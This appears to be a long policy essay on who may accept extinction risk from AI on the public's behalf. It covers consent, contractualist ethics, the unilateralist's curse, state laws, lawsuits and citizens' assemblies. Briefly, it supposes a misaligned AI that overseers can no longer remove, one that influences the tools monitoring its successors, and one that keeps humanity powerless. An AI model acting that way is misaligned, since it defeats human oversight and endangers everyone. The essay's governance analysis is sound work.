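Delegating in stages preserves the option to stop only if overseers can still take back control after something goes wrong. In the example, if overseers could not remove a misaligned AI after the pilot, it might cause the full loss of 900, and the pilot would then carry the entire risk for a tenth of the benefit.

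A drug regulator that lets an AI approve generic medicines can withdraw that power as long as its reviewers still know how to do the work. If it has dismissed them, it may be unable to withdraw the power in practice, even though the law still allows it. Delegating in stages also can't undo harm to patients who have already taken a harmful drug, so early stages should cover decisions that affect few people.

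A company that lets an AI train its successor can reverse the decision by keeping the old model and deleting the new one, but only if someone notices the problem before the new model has influenced the next round of training or the tools that monitor it. A waiting period before a new model joins AI research is therefore well timed, because the company can still discard the model and little else depends on it.

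## Consent to a risk that falls on everyone

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it starts to lift for a ship. The driver asks a passenger, who is travelling with two close relatives, whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so the passenger refuses. Häggström notes that the driver at least asked. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives his company's models may endanger.

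In Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery, waiting is dangerous too. The patient may have only months to live without a bypass, but they might either die during the operation or gain many healthy years from it. The right choice depends on how the patient feels about risk, how much they value years far in the future, and whether a better surgeon may soon be available.

Each comparison leaves something out. The taxi passengers lose only five minutes by waiting, but patients could die if medical AI is delayed. The heart patient decides for themselves, while an AI developer decides for billions of people who differ in age, health and values. In a closer comparison, one taxi passenger is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the bridge. That passenger may want to jump, and a healthy teenager in the next seat may not. The driver can ask them both, but if they disagree, either choice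 exposes one of them to a danger they did not accept.

### Why informed consent does not scale

In medicine, informed consent means that a competent patient who understands a treatment, and is under no pressure, decides whether to have it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, this gives one person with no medical training a veto, even against many expert physicians. The veto holds even when using it does harm. For example, doctors respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion. The encyclopedia also describes a drug that would help many people but that nobody can develop because no one will volunteer to test it.

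In *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, Asveld (2006) counts scale among the most prominent differences between medicine and technology. A medical treatment typically involves one patient, while an AI could put all eight billion people at risk. If everyone had a veto over the AI and only one in a million used it, 8,000 people would still veto it. Häggström reports a dilemma described by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Large projects become impossible if everyone affected has a veto, but without one, some people bear a risk they cannot opt out of, and Hansson thinks it is wrong to call that informed consent.

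A yes-or-no answer is also a poor way to take part in a decision. If people could only approve or reject an AI's release, they couldn't propose keeping it under supervision or testing it for another year.

The closest precedent may be geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming. Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, finds that explicit consent to it is practically impossible. Nobody could ask everyone affected, scientists do not know enough to inform them fully, and a person cannot opt out of a changed atmosphere. All three problems apply to an AI that might cause extinction. Wong also distinguishes consent that gives an institution the right to decide from consent that justifies a risk to the person who bears it. A government with every right to decide about AI would still owe the people it endangers a justification for the risk.

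Some philosophers defend a collective form of consent in which each person's power over a decision depends on how much they have at stake. This works for a new airport, where people living beside the runway could have more say than people who would hear distant planes. It helps less with extinction, because everyone's life is at stake. If that entitles each person to a veto, the original problem returns. Patients who need the AI's cures could then also claim a veto over refusing to delegate.

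### Substitutes for asking everyone

Widespread use of AI does not show that everyone has accepted its risks. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* reports that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, with Meta reporting a billion for Meta AI and Google more than 900 million for Gemini. Even if nobody used more than one of these, about five billion people would use none of them. Users have not clearly agreed either. Someone who drafts emails with a chatbot, perhaps because their employer expects it, has not accepted that the chatbot's developer may let an AI train its successors, and cancelling the subscription would not protect them from extinction.

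People might accept the risk if they understood it, since many of them could expect longer lives in Bostrom's model. Doctors rely on this kind of hypothetical consent when they operate on an unconscious accident victim, but they do so because they cannot ask the patient. Developers could ask a great many of the adults they endanger. A surgeon could not justify operating on an unwilling patient by showing that the operation raised the patient's life expectancy. Keren takes a similar view of the proposal that science policy should follow what an informed public would have decided. That hypothetical decision may be evidence about which policy is best, but it gives nobody the authority to impose that policy.

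People would also disagree about the gamble even with the same information. *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020) argues that two ways of setting acceptable risks ignore differences in people's attitudes to risk, and proposes using the population's average attitude. Suppose half the population would accept a 2% risk of extinction and the other half would accept none. Setting the limit at the average of 1% would still impose a risk on the half that would accept none.

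A fair exchange of risks may not require each person's consent. Even a careful driver may kill a pedestrian, but drivers do not ask pedestrians for permission, and most pedestrians benefit from living in a society with cars. Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path but never flies, is a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Jeb still benefits from living in a society where everyone can pursue their own goals, even if pursuing some of those goals puts others at slight risk.

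At 2016 rates, an American's lifetime risk of dying on the roads is about 0.9%, so a 1% risk of death is not unfair merely because of its size. But the terms of the exchange differ. Most adults can drive and so impose similar risks on one another, while only a few companies can build an AI that might kill everyone. The medical benefits may also be shared much less evenly than the risk. Road accidents also do not threaten to end the society whose freedoms Jeb enjoys.

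Compensation can make some risks fair. The philosopher Rahul Kumar would permit flights over Jeb's farm if airlines took due care and compensated anyone they injured. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, imagines that Jeb has a one-in-a-million chance of losing an arm to falling debris, and that $500,000 would make up for the loss. Paying everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance has the same expected value as paying $500,000 to anyone who loses an arm. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell an injured Jeb that the 50 cents had settled the matter.

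Money cannot compensate a person for their own death, but after an ordinary accident it can support their family. After extinction nobody would be left to pay or be paid, so any payment would have to come in advance. At the American value of $100,000 for a 1% risk of death, paying eight billion people would cost $800 trillion, several times the world's yearly output. The American figure is too high for poorer countries, but even a tenth of the total would be $80 trillion. Cheap, effective medicines could provide part of this compensation, but only to people who received them.

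### Prospects beforehand or losses afterwards

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism requires that an action be justifiable to every person, whether or not they have agreed to it. An action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. People can object only on behalf of one person at a time, so many small complaints cannot together outweigh a large one. On this view, letting one person die is wrong no matter how many headaches it would prevent.

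Contractualists disagree about how to weigh a person's complaint against being put at risk. On the ex ante view, which Frick (2015) defends in *Contractualism and social risk*, the strength of the complaint depends on the possible harm, discounted by its probability. On the ex post view, if somebody is almost certain to suffer the harm, that person's complaint counts in full, even if nobody yet knows who it will be.

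Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the difference between the ex ante and ex post views with an example of Frick's. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. A second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. The second vaccine is better on the ex ante view, but the first is better on the ex post view, because about 1,000 children would die with the second and death is worse than a paralysed leg.

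Frick argues for the second vaccine by first considering a single child. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99, so anyone who cared only about that child would choose it. The same is true of every other child. Whatever happens, the person who chose the vaccine can tell each family that it was the best choice for their child on the evidence available at the time.

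Rüger finds this argument seductive but rejects it, using a case with 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. A villain offers either to shoot the one hostage whose box is made of ordinary glass or to fire at the other 25, who would survive behind stronger glass but be disfigured. If everyone can see who is in the weak box, contractualists of both kinds would save that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. With disfigurement at 9.5 on the same scale, letting the villain shoot into the weak box gives each hostage an expected 9.62, compared with 9.52 for saving its occupant, so the ex ante view favors letting the villain shoot. Rüger sees no reason why hiding the victim's identity should change the answer.

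Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise bring large medical benefits. A person with 40 years left has better prospects with the AI if it would add more than about five months to their life. If everyone's prospects would be at least as good with the AI as without it, Frick's argument supports delegating. If some people would gain nothing, they can complain only about a 1% chance of death. A patient who will die this year without the AI's cure has a much stronger complaint against withholding delegation. On the ex ante view, that one patient's complaint could outweigh the risk to eight billion people, because their smaller complaints can't be added together.

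Endörfer's version of the ex post view may permit such a gamble. In this version, a complaint is certain to count in full only when the chance that at least one person will suffer the harm is close to 100%. If each of eight billion people faced a separate 1% risk of death, about 80 million would die, and many of their complaints would count in full. With a 1% risk of extinction, there is a 99% chance that the AI kills nobody, so contractualists might discount the complaints against taking that risk. Some patients will almost certainly die if people withhold delegation, so the complaints against withholding it count in full.

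This is hard to accept, because both gambles have an expected toll of 80 million deaths, and most people would think the one that might end humanity is at least as bad. Against the most popular versions of both views, Francis argues that people should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to a great many rather than certain harm to a few. On that approach the numbers matter again and, as in the earlier estimates, the choice depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk.

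In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes one compromise between the two views, which is to count both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. Contractualists who adopt it could treat living with a 1% risk of extinction as a burden on everyone, even if the AI turns out to be safe. They would still have to decide how that burden compares with a patient's death.

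### Patients have not agreed to the delay

The people who would die while others withhold delegation have not consented to the delay either. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. A rule that requires everyone's consent to delegate but nobody's consent to wait treats the present situation as if everyone had accepted it, and lets any healthy person who refuses the risk impose the delay on every patient.

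This objection shows that a lack of consent is not enough to rule out delegation. Waiting doesn't have everyone's consent either, so people who favour it need another reason to think that imposing the risk is worse than imposing the delay.

One reason is that causing a death is usually worse than allowing one. A company whose AI kills people has killed them, whereas if it holds the AI back, disease kills the patients. Most people accept a distinction like this, which is why a doctor may not kill one patient to save five with the organs. But the distinction is a matter of degree. In the earlier estimate, a year's delay was justified if it cut extinction risk by at least 0.04 percentage points. Someone who gave ten times as much weight to deaths they caused would require a cut of only 0.004 points, but would still have to delegate if waiting reduced the risk by less than that.

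People also accept some active risks when the alternative is worse. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, city officials dig up hazardous waste near people's homes. This releases dangerous chemicals, but leaving the waste in place would be more dangerous. The officials may go ahead without everyone's consent if they take precautions and warn residents to stay indoors. They should give the warning even if working in secret would injure fewer people, because residents have a strong interest in knowing about the danger and responding to it themselves. An AI company has the same reason to publish its estimate of the risk, although individuals have no similar way to protect themselves from extinction.

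A second reply is that people have a stronger claim not to be endangered than to receive a new benefit. Patients do not usually wrong anyone by declining to test a drug, even if others then go without it. The claim to a benefit can still be strong. Under Scanlon's Rescue Principle, it is wrong not to prevent something very bad when doing so requires only a slight or moderate sacrifice. A company that could safely release a cure but held it back to raise the price would violate this principle. But the principle does not justify risking everyone's life to produce the cure, because most of the sacrifice would then fall on other people.

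Humanity as a whole has a good reason to wait, because people can end a delay but cannot undo extinction. That reason means little to a patient with six months to live, because a year's delay would be as irreversible for them as extinction.

These replies are weakest when a government stops other people from offering a cure. A company that keeps its own AI switched off is declining to help, whereas a government that stops a willing doctor from treating a willing patient is preventing help. The patient's consent should normally be enough if the treatment endangers only the patient. But if the treatment might start a pandemic, the patient cannot consent on behalf of other people, and the government has good reason to step in.

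Patients can agree to try a drug that a supervised AI designed, because the danger falls mainly on them, but they cannot agree on everyone else's behalf to let an unsupervised AI run the laboratory or train its successors. The case for withholding delegation therefore does not justify keeping patients from treatments that supervised AI has already found.

Some people may have less right than others to refuse a risk. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that solar geoengineering may go ahead without the consent of those whose emissions have done most to cause the climate crisis. This argument is hard to apply to medicine, because healthy people who refuse a 1% risk of extinction usually did not cause other people's cancer.

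### Children and people not yet born

Parents can consent to treatment for a young child, but they are supposed to decide in the child's own interest. They may accept dangerous surgery for a child who would otherwise die, but may not put a healthy child through it to save a grandparent. Most children would survive a ten-year delay and could then benefit from a safer AI, so their interests often favour waiting even when their grandparents' do not. But a seriously ill child may need the AI as soon as possible, so parents cannot give a single answer on behalf of all children.

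Nobody can ask people who do not yet exist for their consent. Gunderson (2008) argues in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* that appeals to their actual or presumed consent rest on confusion, and that the principle of informed consent gives no reason to restrict genetic changes that later generations would inherit. Contractualists can avoid the problem because they do not require actual consent. If a power plant will leak radiation in a century, for example, they can ask whether the people living then could reasonably object to a principle that allowed it.

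Extinction leaves no future people to object, so on a strict contractualist view the complaints against risking it must come from people who exist before it happens. A misaligned AI that kept humanity alive but powerless would leave descendants who could complain, although most of them would owe their existence to the decision that harmed them. Parfit suggested letting existing people object for impartial reasons, such as concern for the wellbeing of whoever comes later. That would allow objections to extinction on behalf of future generations, but it would bring back the dispute over how much the good in possible lives should count.

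## Who may accept the risk on the public's behalf

Nobody can get consent from eight billion people one at a time, so anyone who accepts a risk of extinction from AI accepts it for others. Estimating that risk correctly does not entitle them to accept it. A lorry driver may correctly work out that a bridge can carry more than its posted limit, but only the highway authority can raise the limit. A body that is entitled to decide can still decide badly, as the highway authority would if it misjudged the bridge.

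The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, released in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there is both broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". Even if every expert thought a superintelligence safe, its developers would have to wait for the public to accept it. The statement does not specify how to measure buy-in or whether the public of one country is enough.

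Legitimacy comes in degrees. *Democratic AI is Possible*, for example, proposes a scale for judging how democratic a decision about AI is. Five tests cover most of what people could reasonably ask of a decision-maker:

- **Authorisation:** the people at risk, or their representatives, gave the decision-maker this power.
- **Accountability:** those people can demand reasons and remove or punish the decision-maker.
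- **Competence:** the decision-maker understands the AI and the evidence about its risk.
- **Independence:** the decision-maker does not stand to profit from going ahead.
- **Power to stop:** the decision-maker can halt the activity as well as comment on it.

Accountability usually works after the event, when voters remove a minister or a court fines a company. After extinction there would be no voters or courts, so accountability for this risk has to come while the decision can still be changed.

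### Company leaders

In an interview in autumn 2026, Sam Altman said that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Altman was explaining how OpenAI's approach to safety guardrails differs from Anthropic's, and did not mention extinction. But if a company leader needs authority to accept "bad things" on the world's behalf, they need far more to accept a risk of extinction.

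Companies have a serious defence for accepting the risk without asking the public. If a careless rival would otherwise build a more dangerous AI, a company that builds a safer one first has made everyone safer. A passenger who grabs the wheel from a drunk driver does not need a vote from the other passengers. Company leaders also know more about their systems than any official does, so they may be the best judges of whether such action is needed.

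A passenger who takes the wheel from a drunk driver should pull over, but a company that races ahead of rivals it considers less careful keeps going. Every company in the race can believe it is the most careful, but at most one can be right. Each company's efforts to stay ahead give the others a reason to hurry.

The defence is more convincing from a company that supports rules binding everyone, itself included. Some leaders have moved in this direction. After Dario Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, Altman agreed within hours, and both promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, and wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. That pressure supports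 the claim that one company's restraint would achieve little. But the employees' request also makes the race look less inevitable, since many of the people who would supposedly "build it anyway" would like a way to slow down together.

Companies' greater knowledge is a reason to consult them, but they can't infer from it how much danger other people are willing to live with. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that companies' policies rely on capability thresholds, which the companies write themselves. A company that sets the threshold, tests its own model and decides whether the model has passed is judging its own case. Outside evaluators help less if the company hires them and they apply the company's thresholds.

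The public also cannot easily remove a company's leaders. OpenAI tried to address its conflict of interest by putting a nonprofit board with a duty to humanity in charge. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas argue in IAI's *We need to democratize AI* that this structure lacked accountability mechanisms. According to Democracy Without Borders, they propose replacing the appointed board members with a citizens' assembly chosen from all over the world, or adding such an assembly to the board. Anthropic's voluntary delay shows that a company can stop itself for a while, but the people who ordered the delay can also end it.

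### When the most optimistic estimate decides

Even a company with good motives can impose a risk on the public that most of its peers consider too high. Suppose five companies could each launch the same kind of AI, and all agree that launching is right only if the risk of catastrophe is below 5%. They study the evidence separately and estimate the risk at 3%, 8%, 9%, 11% and 14%. The company that estimated 3% launches, and the public bears the risk even though the other four companies held back and the median estimate was 9%.

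*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that if each person acts on their own judgement, somebody will go ahead more often than is best, even when everyone involved cares only about the common good. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's worth.

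The chance that at least one company launches a dangerous AI grows with the number of companies. Suppose each one has a 20% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous AI to be safe. With one company, the chance of a launch is 20%. With five whose errors are independent, it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With ten, it is 89%.

Letting any company veto a launch creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic company then decides. In the table, five hypothetical companies each have a 20% chance of mistaking a dangerous AI for one that is safe enough to launch, and the same chance of making the opposite mistake.

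| Who must agree to a launch | Chance of launching a dangerous AI | Chance of launching a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one company | 67% | Almost 100% |
| At least three of the five | 6% | 94% |
| All five | 0.03% | 33% |

A majority vote does well on both counts. Bostrom and his colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. A company could apply a version of this principle without a formal vote. If it learns that four competent rivals have considered the same question and held back, it should suspect that its own estimate of the risk is too low.

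The benefit of voting depends on the companies making different mistakes. If all five rely on the same flawed test, they will make the same mistake, and a majority vote will launch the dangerous AI 20% of the time. The curse is also weaker in that case, since five companies acting separately would do no worse than one.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history gives the principle little support, which Bostrom and his colleagues concede. People who acted without society's approval have often done good, and the principle might have stopped them. This objection is strong for whistleblowers and scientists with unpopular theories, but much weaker for extinction risks, because the historical record could not include a unilateral act that killed everyone.

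### National governments

An elected government does better than a company on most of the tests. Voters chose it and can replace it, and it can hire experts and order companies to stop. Its independence is more doubtful, since a government can want to win the AI race as much as any company. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

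The greatest difficulty is that most of the people at risk live outside the United States, which has about 340 million people, or 4% of the world's population. A 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, about 3.4 million of them American. Even if every American voted to accept the risk, about 96% of the expected deaths would be among people who had no vote.

International law gives people in other countries some protection in principle. In the Trail Smelter case, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes that had damaged land across the border in Washington State. It awarded compensation and ordered limits on future emissions. A foreign government could use the same principle to object to a dangerous AI, but if the risk is extinction, it would have to object before any harm occurred.

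A government has a stronger claim to stop its own companies from endangering other countries than to allow it, because it doesn't need foreigners' permission to protect them. Stopping the companies can still harm patients abroad who would have gained from the AI, so a government that imposes a delay owes those patients an explanation and, where possible, the benefits of supervised AI.

People disagree about whether the US government already has the power to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could require a slowdown today with almost no preparation. A commenter replied that no existing law allows this, and that passing a new one would take more time than the forecasts leave. A proposed federal framework would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's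 *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed evaluator would therefore lack the power to stop a release, even if its experts were excellent.

### What the state laws require

In the absence of federal rules, several US states have passed their own. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes two of these laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in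 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Faegre Drinker reports that Connecticut passed whistleblower protections for advanced AI in May 2026.

None of these duties sets a maximum probability of extinction. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. It leaves each large developer to describe its own thresholds. A developer could publish its framework, follow it and report every incident, and still run a risk that most people would refuse.

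The laws do not authorise such a risk either. Requiring a company to disclose a danger does not permit the company to create it, just as a factory that reports its emissions may still be liable for poisoning a river. The laws mainly improve accountability. Whistleblowers and auditors can reveal that a company has broken its own promises, and legislators can use these findings to write stricter rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes its approach as "trust but verify". Auditors can verify that a company has kept to its own limit, but somebody else must decide whether that limit is acceptable.

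Legislators who wanted to set a numerical limit on risk would find little agreed guidance. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. That is a reason to revise any legal limit regularly, but a law without a limit leaves the choice to the companies.

### An international body

A body with members from every country would come closer to representing everyone at risk. But many of the governments appointing them would not have been freely elected, so a country's approval may not mean that its people agree.

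The more countries that must approve a decision, the harder it is to make. Suppose each of the 193 UN members had a veto over launching a superintelligence and, independently, a 99% chance of approving a safe one. The chance that all would approve it is only 14%. Majority voting would avoid this problem, but powerful countries rarely let a majority overrule them on matters of security. In the UN Security Council, for example, the United States and China can each block any binding resolution.

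International bodies also tend to be better at inspecting than at enforcing. The International Atomic Energy Agency can examine nuclear sites and report a violation to the Security Council, but it cannot shut down a weapons programme by itself. An AI agency on this model might have competent, fairly independent staff and still depend on the US and Chinese governments to act on its findings.

A treaty between only the countries that host the leading AI companies would have more power, since those governments can shut down data centres on their own territory, but less authority, because people in Nigeria or Brazil would face the same risk without being represented. Such a treaty is easier to justify if it only restricts AI. If its members also wanted to approve a launch with a 1% risk of extinction, they would be accepting that risk for people who had no say, as a single electorate would, though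 for fewer people.

### The courts

On 12 November 2026, the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. They argue that the companies have violated a California unfair competition statute by endangering public health and disrupting people's use of their computers and other property.

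The complaint relies partly on warnings from company leaders. Amodei, for instance, said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the groups want the court to treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as an unlawful practice in itself. The day after the groups filed the suit, no company had responded in court and no judge had ruled.

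A court is independent of the companies and can order them to stop, which CAISI could not do under the proposed federal framework. But a judge's authority comes from existing law, and legislators did not write an unfair competition statute to settle how much extinction risk humanity should accept. The groups could lose simply because the statute does not cover their complaint, even if the risk is unacceptable. If they won, the order would bind only the companies they sued, and a Chinese rival could continue.

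In September 2026, by contrast, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

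Competition law exists for a good reason, since companies that agree to hold back a product can also use the agreement to keep prices high. But it also makes the unilateralist's curse harder to escape. Companies that fear a lawsuit may avoid comparing risk estimates or promising one another to wait, and then the most optimistic one decides. A government could remove much of this difficulty by imposing the limit itself, because companies would then be obeying a law, not making a private agreement. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

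### What the public thinks

Hendrix compares five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The polls worded the question differently, which may explain part of the range. Democrats were more worried than Republicans in the polls that reported results by party.

Austin cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. The pause question combines two policies, so some people may have supported it mainly because they dislike having a data centre nearby.

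Worry about extinction from AI is common but seldom decides how people vote. In a June 2026 poll by The Argument, a US magazine, 27% of respondents thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. This low ranking weakens any claim that an election has authorised a particular AI policy. Democrats won back control of Congress in November 2026 while stressing the need to regulate AI, but if most of their voters cared more about something else, the result is weak evidence of how much AI risk those voters would accept.

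None of these questions measures what risk people would accept. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might still take a 0.1% chance of extinction for a cure for cancer, while someone happy with the pace might refuse that chance if they knew about it. A more useful survey would present several levels of risk, the benefits expected from delegation and the losses expected from a few years' delay, and ask the same questions in many countries.

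Even a perfect survey could not authorise a launch. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, writes that polls give only broad indicators of how the public might judge different proposals. Respondents expect to give an opinion, not to make a binding decision for others, and may have thought about the question for less than a minute. Nobody has argued the other side to them, and the pollster chose the options. People who take part in an election agree to be bound by the result under shared rules, but if 60% of a survey sample accepted a 1% risk, the other 40% would have made no such agreement. Polls can still be strong evidence against a company's claim that the public supports it.

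### A citizens' assembly for the world

A citizens' assembly tries to correct some of the faults of a poll. Its organisers choose members by lottery to resemble the wider population, and the members hear evidence and discuss it before they decide. Landemore and two colleagues (2023) argued for a global and democratic approach to AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity, be independent of AI companies and national governments, and help to slow the race between them.

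Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the others then go hungry. The stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. Every company would prefer the slowdown, but each races because it does not trust the others to wait.

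Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each company, racing is worth 4 whatever the others do, and slowing down while another company races is worth nothing. A company with one rival should slow down if it thinks the rival has more than a 40% chance of doing the same. With four rivals who decide independently, it needs to be about 80% confident in each, because the slowdown fails if any one of them races. If something can raise the companies' confidence that far, nobody has to force them to slow down.

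Landemore and Tang think this takes verification and a witness every side believes. Outside evaluators could check whether a company is keeping to the agreed pace. But a rival company has little reason to trust evaluators the first company brought in, and a rival government has even less. An assembly that owes nothing to any company or country would more likely be believed.

The argument depends on every country preferring a shared slowdown to winning the race. If a country values winning at 12 and a shared slowdown at 10, it will race even when it is certain its rival would wait. Trump's remark about winning suggests that some leaders may see it this way. The assembly could then show that a country was breaking the agreement but could not persuade it to comply.

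Members of an assembly chosen by lottery could not judge whether a safety test had missed a model's hidden motives, but they could judge how much risk is worth taking for earlier cures, because this depends on values as well as technical facts. A sensible arrangement would let the assembly set a risk limit in advance, have independent experts estimate each system's risk, and let the assembly review afterwards whether officials had respected the limit.

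Members would still have to learn enough to avoid being misled. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have a national council of 100 representative people choose between possible constitutions for AI. Members would receive a three-month briefing before starting their two-year terms, and experts in government and industry would prepare the training materials. That would make the council more competent but somewhat less independent, since companies could influence what members learn about the risks of the companies' own products. Critics of the industry should have an equal part in preparing the briefing.

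A global citizens' assembly would be too slow to rule on every new model, but it could set a general limit and revisit it each year. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate brought together 150 people over seven weekends, according to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, and a global assembly would also need to organise translation and travel. A three-month briefing alone would use up the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants companies to wait before using a new model for research.

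Landemore's earlier essay for Noema proposes a faster start. AI companies would use their chatbots to consult people around the world and write a first draft of public principles for AI within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online, and local, national and finally global assemblies could later revise or replace it. Anthropic has shown that the first step is technically possible by using an AI to interview nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries in one week.

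Consulting the public this quickly would have drawbacks. The interviews reached only people who already used Anthropic's AI, and a chatbot that summarises their answers may distort them. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that leading models often express more extreme values than the average person in the countries surveyed, and tend to flatten moral differences. The companies would also be running a consultation about limits on themselves. Landemore accepts that the resulting document would have limited legitimacy, but argues that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. That comparison works for principles that people can revise, but later generations might not exist to correct a decision to accept a risk of extinction.

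Landemore expects the principles this process produces to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners invoke. Countries that refused to join could lose access to joint safety research or favourable deals on computer chips. These penalties might influence a country that needs foreign chips, but they would have much less effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the leading ones. A government that thought it was about to win the AI race could also ignore them.

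The make-up of the assembly adds to this difficulty. If it had 1,000 members, chosen in proportion to world population, about 40 would be American and 170 Chinese. That would be fair to the people at risk, but the two governments with the most power over AI might be unwilling to obey a body in which their citizens together held about a fifth of the seats.

A lottery gives everyone an equal chance of taking part, but it gives no one the power to choose or dismiss the members. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that research on AI and democracy relies too heavily on random selection and deliberation, and should pay more attention to the lasting groups through which citizens influence politics. A temporary assembly might set a risk limit of one in a million and then disband, leaving nobody to defend the limit when a company asked for an exception. A permanent assembly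 with rotating members could defend its limit for longer, but would still need governments to make it legally binding.

The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that includes several research groups, wants to build citizens' deliberation into international AI governance, including the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. This could give an assembly an official audience even without a world parliament. Governments could go further by promising in advance to adopt the assembly's limit unless their own legislatures voted publicly to reject it. A country could still refuse, but its leaders would have to explain to their voters, and to everyone else at risk, why they wanted to accept more danger than the assembly allowed.
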